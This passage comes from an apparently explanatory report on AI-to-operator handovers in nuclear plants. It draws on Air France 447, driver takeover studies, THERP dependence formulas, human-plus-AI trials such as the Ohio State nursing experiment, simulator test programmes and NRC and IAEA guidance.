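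The times in the table should describe a slow crew rather than an average one. Crews' times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as in the earlier example of rushed operators. If half of crews take more than nine minutes to notice and diagnose the leak, about 6% will need more than the 14 minutes allowed. If the five-minute margin is added, fewer than one in 200 would run out of time. ONR also recommends checking whether a small delay could suddenly and greatly change the outcome. Here, a five-minute delay in the alert would use up the whole margin.

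### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board. This account comes from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator.

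The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. When the autopilot disconnected, one of them acknowledged the transfer almost immediately by saying "I have the controls." But that pilot had no clear idea what had failed, and raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet and lost speed.

A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection. It meant that the wings were close to meeting the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had stalled and was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

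The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds before the crash, but less than one minute before the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover control by the time the captain came back. The useful time for a handover ends when recovery becomes unlikely, which may be long before the physical damage.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but no message on the pilots' system display identified this as the problem. The display listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in how the flight controls worked. It also gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have led the pilots to think the main danger was flying too fast. An alert sounded in the cockpit for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

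BEA attributes the first reactions partly to surprise and stress. The pilots had practised losing their speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the messages that appeared on the flight. They had not been trained in that procedure or in flying by hand at high altitude. Crews in earlier incidents had reacted similarly. Almost all those that heard the stall warning thought it was irrelevant, and none of them applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed.

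According to BEA, the aircraft's controls would have kept it almost level if the pilot had done little or nothing to raise or lower the nose, although the pilot had to make moderate corrections to keep the wings level. Plant designers can apply this principle deliberately by making sure that the equipment stays steady for several minutes after the AI hands over control, so that a startled operator who does nothing at first does not make things worse.

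The pilots also lost track of who was flying. The second copilot took control, and the first took it back almost immediately without announcing it. Later both moved their controls at once. In a control room, a permanent display of who controls each piece of equipment would make this kind of confusion less likely.

In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter over the crash, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies had denied the charges, and a lower court had cleared them in 2023. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that the legal battle would continue. Companies that supply or operate automation therefore can't assume the law will hold only the crew responsible for a failed takeover.

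### Studies of drivers taking over

Far more experiments have measured takeovers from automated cars than from automated plants. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when the alert included a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a phone or doing a visual task other than driving.

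In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took from about two seconds to almost 26 to take over control when there was no emergency. A system designed for the average driver would give many of the slower ones too little time to take over.

A fast response can also be a poor one. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those with seven, but generally drove worse afterwards. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Engineers testing a plant handover should therefore measure how long the crew takes to stabilise the plant, as well as how soon someone touches the controls.

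The takeover times measured in driving studies do not apply to plants. A driver can see most of the danger through the windscreen and usually needs only to brake or steer. The operator in the tank example has to infer a hidden leak from several instruments, agree on a plan with colleagues and wait minutes to see whether it worked. Timing in the driving studies usually stops when the driver brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel. The equivalent in a plant would be selecting manual control, which could take two seconds, but the diagnosis could take another 12 minutes.

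### What a handover message should contain

When a plant relies on a quick human response, ONR expects the alarm to be obvious and unambiguous, the action to be simple and set out in the operating instructions, and the operator to get feedback on whether it worked. Flight 447 is another reason to name the failed measurement or function directly. A message for a handover 25 minutes into the leak could contain the following.

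| Item | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | AI flow control is off. Backup controller is holding 40 kg/s. | Assuming that the AI is still responding |
| The problem | Tank 1 is losing 20 kg/s more than the pumps are drawing. Cause unknown. | Searching through the effects for the cause |
| Doubtful readings | None found. All tank level gauges agree. | Relying on a failed instrument |
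| Recent AI actions | No valve or pump changes in the last ten minutes. | Mistaking the AI's adjustments for a plant fault |
| Time left | Tank 1 will be too low in about 35 minutes at this rate. | Acting too hastily or too late |
| First step | Begin the procedure for falling tank level. | Improvising when a procedure exists |
| If nobody acts | Tank 2 will open automatically in 30 minutes. | Expecting the AI to deal with it |

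The message states that the cause is unknown and leaves out the AI's best guess, because the crew might follow a wrong guess. The leak could grow, so the time left is only an estimate, and the display should keep updating it.

Seven lines are too many to read at a glance. The first three items should be visible at once, with the rest directly below them. Operators also need to see the same layout in training, because a format they first see in an emergency will take longer to read.

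### Handing over during an alarm flood

An AI is most likely to hand over control when a plant is in trouble, and many alarms may already be active in the control room. The handover can add many more. If an AI that controls 12 valves stops working, and each valve has its own "automatic control lost" alarm, the crew gets 12 alarms for one event. The software should group them under a single handover message and keep the full list available.

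Alarms about the plant itself need more careful filtering because, as Bye points out, operators often recognise the state of the plant from the pattern of its alarms. A filter that removed most of them to make room for the handover message could remove the pattern too. Bye suggests that a language model might help with alarm floods by supplementing the operators' own analysis, which would leave the original alarms in place.

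The handover alert needs a sound that the control room uses for nothing else, and the operator must be able to silence it without cancelling the message. On Flight 447, the button that silenced the continuous alert was unlit and sat beside a lit button for a different warning. One of the pilots pressed the lit button, possibly to stop the noise.

A plant alarm should also stay on when the reading that triggered it becomes invalid, with a note that the reading has failed. The stall warning on Flight 447 stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, the pilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

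### Returning control to the AI

The autopilot on Flight 447 could come back on only if a pilot pressed a button, but the flight director, an advisory display with bars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times without any action by the crew. When the bars returned shortly before the continuous stall warning, they were guiding the pilot towards a climb of 1,400 feet a minute instead of towards the original altitude, and the crew never mentioned the change.

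The BEA thinks the bars probably played a role in the accident, because their reappearance implied that their guidance was valid again. It questioned whether they should return automatically. The same concern applies to advisory AI. If an AI system stops giving recommendations because it does not recognise the state of the plant, they should not reappear merely because a confidence score has risen above a threshold. The operator should have to switch them back on.

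For an AI that controls equipment, a plant could require all of these conditions before control goes back:

- **The crew knows why the AI handed over.** Normal readings are not enough, because an intermittent sensor fault may recur.
- **The plant is steady and in a state that the AI has handled in tests.** As with a fallback controller, the condition for return should be stricter than the condition for handover, with a minimum waiting time.
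- **The AI has up-to-date information about the plant.** In the tank example, it would need to know that the crew has isolated a pipe and that the pumps are now drawing from the second tank.
- **The AI's first command matches the current settings.** If the operator has set the flow to 40 kilograms a second and the AI still has a target of 55, the flow will jump as soon as the AI takes over.
- **A named operator returns control deliberately.** The display then shows which functions the AI has and which remain with the crew.

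The AI can demonstrate several of these before it controls anything. For example, it could spend ten minutes displaying the commands it would send while the operator kept running the pumps. If the AI kept proposing 55 kilograms a second, the operator would see the mismatch and could refuse to return control. This check would not show how the AI would respond to another leak, so the crew should not take agreement during a quiet period as proof that the AI can handle the next disturbance.

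Returning functions to the AI one at a time limits the effect of a mistake. For example, the operator might let the AI control the flow again but keep the tank valves in manual. If the AI hands control back to the operator again soon afterwards for the same reason, it should stay out of service until engineers have examined it. With each repeated transfer, the crew could lose track of whether the AI or the operator was in control, and each transfer would begin with less water in the tank.

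## Testing the AI and the crew together

Even a plant with a good handover procedure may have no estimate of how often its crew and its AI will make a wrong decision together. Developers usually measure an AI's accuracy on its own, and risk analysts usually estimate how often operators make mistakes when working without an AI. Multiplying the two error rates to get a combined rate can make the plant look far safer than it is.

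### Why the error rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose an AI adviser misdiagnoses 2% of faults, and an operator working without it would misdiagnose 1%. If their errors were independent, the operator would miss 1% of the AI's mistakes, and two faults in 10,000 would end in an undetected error.

But the 1% describes an operator who faces ordinary faults and has not seen the AI's answer. The rate may be much higher for a hard fault with a wrong diagnosis already on the screen. The correct calculation is:

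probability of an undetected error = probability that the AI is wrong × probability that the operator misses the error when the AI is wrong

Testing the AI alone gives the first probability, but the second depends on how operators respond to this AI's mistakes, so testing operators alone does not give it.

### The THERP formulas

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make mistakes in a plant, and it has long had to account for errors that are not independent. For example, a technician who sets one instrument wrongly is more likely to set the next one wrongly too. One of the most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives THERP's five formulas for the chance of failing a task after failing the one before it,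 where p is the chance of failing the second task if the two are independent.

The table applies them to the example, treating the AI's diagnosis as the first task and the operator's check as the second, with p at 1%.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the operator misses an AI error | Undetected errors in 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 12 |
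| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 30 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 101 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 |

With high dependence, about one fault in 100 ends in an undetected error, roughly 50 times the rate for independent errors. An operator working alone would also get about one in 100 wrong, so the AI would not improve accuracy, even if the operator never made a mistake when the AI was right.

Each formula has the form a + (1 − a)p, where a is the degree of dependence. THERP sets a at 0, 5%, about 14%, 50% or 100%. According to Yang and Park, the handbook documented no basis for these values and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. In the example, choosing "high" instead of "moderate" more than triples the number of undetected errors.

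Yang and Park show how to estimate a from an experiment. If w people fail the first task and m of them also fail the second, then:

a = (m/w − p)/(1 − p)

Yang and Park applied this to students who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For one pair of actions, four of the 12 students failed the first, and one of those four also failed the second. If p is assumed to be 0.1%, a is about 25%. If one more of the four had failed the second action, a would have been about 50%. Across the eight pairs they list as examples, a ranges from 20% to 100%, with each value based on 12 to 16 trials. They used students because professional operators made too few errors on such a simple simulator.

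### Why the formulas may not fit an AI

Analysts using THERP set the level of dependence by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. An AI's diagnosis and an operator's check would seem close on all three, since both concern the same fault, on the same screen, within minutes. But other factors probably matter with an AI too, such as how often it has been right before and how plausible its mistake looks. An operator might reject an absurd diagnosis every time but accept a plausible wrong one most of the time, so no single value of a would describe both cases.

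The formulas also assume that a first error never makes a second one less likely. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, note that probability theory allows an error to make a later success more likely. An operator who notices one strange recommendation may check the next few more carefully. Yang and Park's method would record this as zero dependence, because it sets any negative result to zero.

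In their preliminary analysis, dependence between two actions was about 28 percentage points higher when the actions involved different kinds of mental work. The researchers suggest that such actions may be parts of one continuous task, such as diagnosing a fault and then responding to it. An AI's diagnosis followed by an operator's action would be such a pair, so it may show the same dependence. Dependence was about 26 points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which is a further reason to let operators check the AI against separate instruments. Both results come from students in a single scenario, and the six factors studied explained only about 37% of the variation.

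Bye is more optimistic about using existing methods. Most modern ones start from the person's role, so Bye thinks analysts can still use them when the technology changes. Bye also thinks AI may not create kinds of failure beyond those of ordinary automation. An analyst could use an existing method to list the ways an operator might respond wrongly to an AI, but the method's error rates may not apply, so the analyst would still need an experiment to find out how often each happens.

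### The Ohio State study

A good example is the nursing experiment in Morey, Rayo and Woods's *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). It tested people and an AI together while varying the AI's performance from helpful to misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

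Each participant reviewed ten patients remotely and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. Every display included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions:

- the patient's data with no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of the need for emergency care
- AI notes marking the relevant data
- both the prediction and the notes

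Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the prediction was most wrong. A fall that large is possible if the score measures how well the ratings separate emergencies from other patients. Such a fall would mean participants were more worried about the patients who were safe than about those in danger.

The notes did little to prevent this, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have had a weaker effect, but the experiment did not test other designs.

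An average over realistic cases would have hidden the problem. Suppose the AI is right in 98 cases out of 100 and improves performance by 55% in each, but is badly wrong in the other two and reduces performance by 100%. Performance still improves by about 52% on average. A plant that reported only this average would not learn that its operators do badly in the two cases where they are the only check on the AI. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend measuring people and AI together, and reporting results separately for good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

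The collapse would probably be a different size in a control room. Most participants were still in training, and 12 nurses are too few to show how professionals respond. Participants also worked alone and gave ratings, while a reactor crew talks, checks instruments and sees how the plant responds to its actions. The experiment is more useful to a plant as a model for designing a test than as an estimate of how often operators would follow bad advice.

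The Ohio State group also proposes that a machine should show people where its model of the world is wrong, even when it has not detected the error. A plant's display could plot the measured water level beside the level implied by the AI's diagnosis. If the AI attributed a falling reading to a faulty gauge, the crew could see whether the other gauges' readings were falling too.

### How people change as they use an AI

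A test of ten cases in one sitting can't show how people will treat an AI after a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI and other algorithms that help people make decisions or complete tasks. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects, which the table illustrates with invented figures. In this example, crews that have never used the AI diagnose 80% of difficult faults correctly.

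| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the AI, against never having it | 88% − 80% = +8 points |
| Habituation | A year of use, against first use | 84% − 88% = −4 points |
| Global | A year of use, against never having it | 84% − 80% = +4 points |
| Skilling | AI removed after a year, against never having it | 76% − 80% = −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short trial would show an eight-point gain here, but half of it disappears within a year. The skilling effect matters most for handovers because it measures how well people cope when the AI stops helping.

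Some trials switch the AI on and off at random from one case to the next. This can bias the comparison, because people who have used the AI on earlier cases may behave differently on cases without it. With fully habituated crews, such a trial would compare 84% with 76% and measure a gain of eight points, twice the true global effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to groups that always have the AI, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. This design separates the effects but gives less precise estimates for the same number of participants. It assumes that one person's use of the AI does not affect another's decisions. Operators on the same shift constantly influence one another, so a plant should assign whole crews, rather than individuals, to the groups. It should also keep the AI unchanged throughout the trial, as the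 method requires.

### A simulator programme for a plant

Researchers can use a full-scope simulator to study how crews respond when the AI is wrong, so a plant doesn't have to wait for a real accident to find out. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, it would take about 1,000 ordinary exercises to observe 20 of its errors. Researchers who deliberately insert wrong advice need only 20 exercises. Measuring how often the AI itself fails takes far more tests.

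Suppose 20 crews each face one wrong recommendation and ten follow it. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Multiplying that by the AI's 2% error rate gives an undetected error rate of 0.54% to 1.46%. The range is wide, but even its lower end is about 27 times the 0.02% expected if the AI and the crew made errors independently.

The result is useful only if the inserted errors resemble those the AI makes. Engineers can take some from the AI's failures in earlier tests and ask experienced instructors to add others that would be dangerous if a crew believed them. A programme also needs exercises in which the AI is right, silent or late, because each makes different demands on the crew.

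| AI's behaviour | Example | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It identifies a failed pressure transmitter | Time until the crew takes over the spray by hand |
| Wrong | It blames a faulty gauge for a real leak from the water tank | Share of crews that find the leak before the second tank opens automatically |
| Silent because it missed something | It reports one damaged steam generator when there are two | Share of crews that isolate both |
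| Declines to answer | It displays "unable to assess" during a leak | Time until the crew begins its own diagnosis |
| Late | It hands over the tank leak at minute 35, five minutes after the latest useful time | Whether the crew leaves the automatic backup to do its job |

Other crews need to face the same faults without the AI, so that evaluators can tell how much the AI affects performance. Because faults differ in difficulty, evaluators should pair each fault with several kinds of AI behaviour, using a different crew each time. No crew should face the same fault twice, because they would recognise it.

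Some test faults should be new to both the AI and the crew, since handover matters most in those situations. The best choice is a type of accident missing from the AI's training data that the crew has not practised, like the two damaged steam generators in the Halden exercise.

The proportion of wrong advice also affects the results. If half the recommendations in a session are wrong, crews will soon stop believing any of them. A more realistic test would let crews use the AI in ordinary training for several months, with mostly correct advice, and then insert an error without announcing it. Instructors must explain the error afterwards so that nobody leaves with a false idea of how the plant works.

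Bye suggests, as "a wild idea", giving operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them active. This would suit a simulator. In a running plant, it would add deliberate errors to the AI's own mistakes, and a busy crew could act on the bad advice before anyone corrected it.

The number of crews limits what a trial can detect. Suppose 10% of crews misdiagnose a fault without AI, and 50% do when the AI is wrong. A trial would need about 20 crews in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI's error raised the rate only to 30%, the trial would need about 60 in each. One plant has too few crews for this, so companies with similar control rooms would have to pool their results. Counting each operator separately would not help, because members of a crew do not decide independently.

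Researchers should fix their measures and pass mark before the first session. Otherwise they could examine dozens of outcomes and report the few that favour the AI. The main measures should come from the simulator's record of the plant, such as whether cooling continued, rather than from ratings of trust. Researchers also need to record what the crew believed and which instruments it checked, because a crew can reach a safe result by luck.

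The pass mark can come from the same error rates as before. Suppose correct advice halves the crew's errors, from 1% to 0.5%, and the AI is right 98% of the time. If f is the share of wrong recommendations that crews follow, the AI improves on the crew alone only if:

(0.98 × 0.5%) + (2% × f) < 1%

This means f must be below about 26%. If 11 different crews each received a wrong recommendation and all rejected it, that would show with 95% confidence that f is below this limit. The limit should be stricter if errors that begin with the AI do more damage than the crew's own. The plant would also need to repeat at least the exercises with wrong advice whenever developers retrained the model or changed how its answers appear.

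### What regulators require and what they advise

None of the NRC rules described earlier requires a plant to test an AI and its crew in this way. Section 50.54 is binding, but it mainly governs who may operate the controls and who must consent. Part 53 is binding only on plants licensed under it. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors specialists at the NRC, argue that new reactors change what it means to operate a plant. According to Marlin's forum summary of the article, Part 53 makes human factors engineering mandatory for new designs. Human factors engineering covers how a design fits the people who use it, which is much broader than a test of AI errors.

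The NRC's guidance comes closer to testing the AI and the crew together. Its reviewers, following a guide called NUREG-0711, expect a company to validate a new control room by having crews run realistic scenarios in a simulator. A company could add wrong, missing and late AI output to those scenarios without creating a separate process. The guide is not itself a legal requirement.

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of how well its regulatory framework would suit AI. The Southwest Research Institute compared possible uses of AI with the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply but do not bind companies. The NRC now summarises the assessment as finding the framework "generally sufficient", though more guidance could help in some areas.

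The assessment found potential gaps in 71 US guides and sorted them into eight categories, which Nuclear Engineering International describes. Some guides assume that a person will do a task that an AI could do. Others cover testing before start-up but may leave out tests that an AI would need. The gap most relevant to handovers concerns training and human factors. The guides leave unclear whether operators should train only on the controls that people still use, and whether an AI should have a switch for handing over to them in special circumstances.

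An NRC working group then considered how to address the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists six recommendations the group received from the institute. Four call for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and checking an AI's calculations. The other two are to study other agencies' work and to run a pilot programme. Guidance on rare events would help with the novel faults in a simulator programme, but none of the six specifically calls for testing crews and AI together.

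The working group preferred new guidance documents and ranked new rulemaking among its least preferred options. Guidance is quicker to change as the technology develops, but a company may choose another way to comply. Dennis notes that without guidance, both the company and the reviewer find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

The NRC has been working on this with two national laboratories. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which one laboratory supplies a mock application for an AI with a safety role and the other supplies a framework for evaluating it. According to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the example system monitors the condition of equipment, and a draft report was ready for discussion in March 2026. Engineers usually have time to check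 an AI that monitors equipment, so the exercise may not resolve the harder questions about an AI adviser in the control room.

Slides from May 2026 list four factors the NRC might use to decide how closely to examine such a monitoring system: the equipment's importance to risk, what the monitoring system does, the consequences if it fails, and how well proven the technology is. How people respond to a wrong output is not a separate factor. Reviewers could include it under the consequences of failure, but they would need evidence from people using the system.

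Joint tests could also become important for staffing. In *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), the NRC expects to deal with alternatives to the minimum number of operators, staffing validation, and remote and autonomous operation. If a company wants a smaller crew because an AI will help, its trials should show that the smaller crew can cope when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

The NRC's website may not use the term "AI" for this work. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" ("SI") in its communications. The new term refers to the same technologies, including ordinary machine learning, so an "SI-enabled" plant monitor is not necessarily more capable than one described as AI a year earlier. The name change adds no testing requirement.

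The clearest advice to evaluate people and AI together is in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025. When an AI depends on a user, the report recommends considering that user's performance in the evaluation. It points out that a person who accepts every recommendation is not a backstop. It also recommends drills in which staff respond to AI failures and switch to manual control. The report is not binding and does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states. It describes regulatory requirements for AI in nuclear work as "nascent".

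The IAEA suggests introducing an autonomous system in stages. The AI first makes recommendations while the plant runs as before, then takes on more work under supervision, and may finally run without supervision. The plant should document this plan and specify measures for deciding whether the AI is performing adequately at each level of oversight.

Good results in the supervised stages do not by themselves justify moving to the last stage. If the AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and operators correct 19, only one affects the plant, but all 20 would without the operators. The plant therefore needs to record each AI decision before anyone corrects it, and to judge the AI on those records before reducing supervision. Months of routine operation may also pass without a serious fault, so the plant would need simulator exercises before each increase in the AI's authority.
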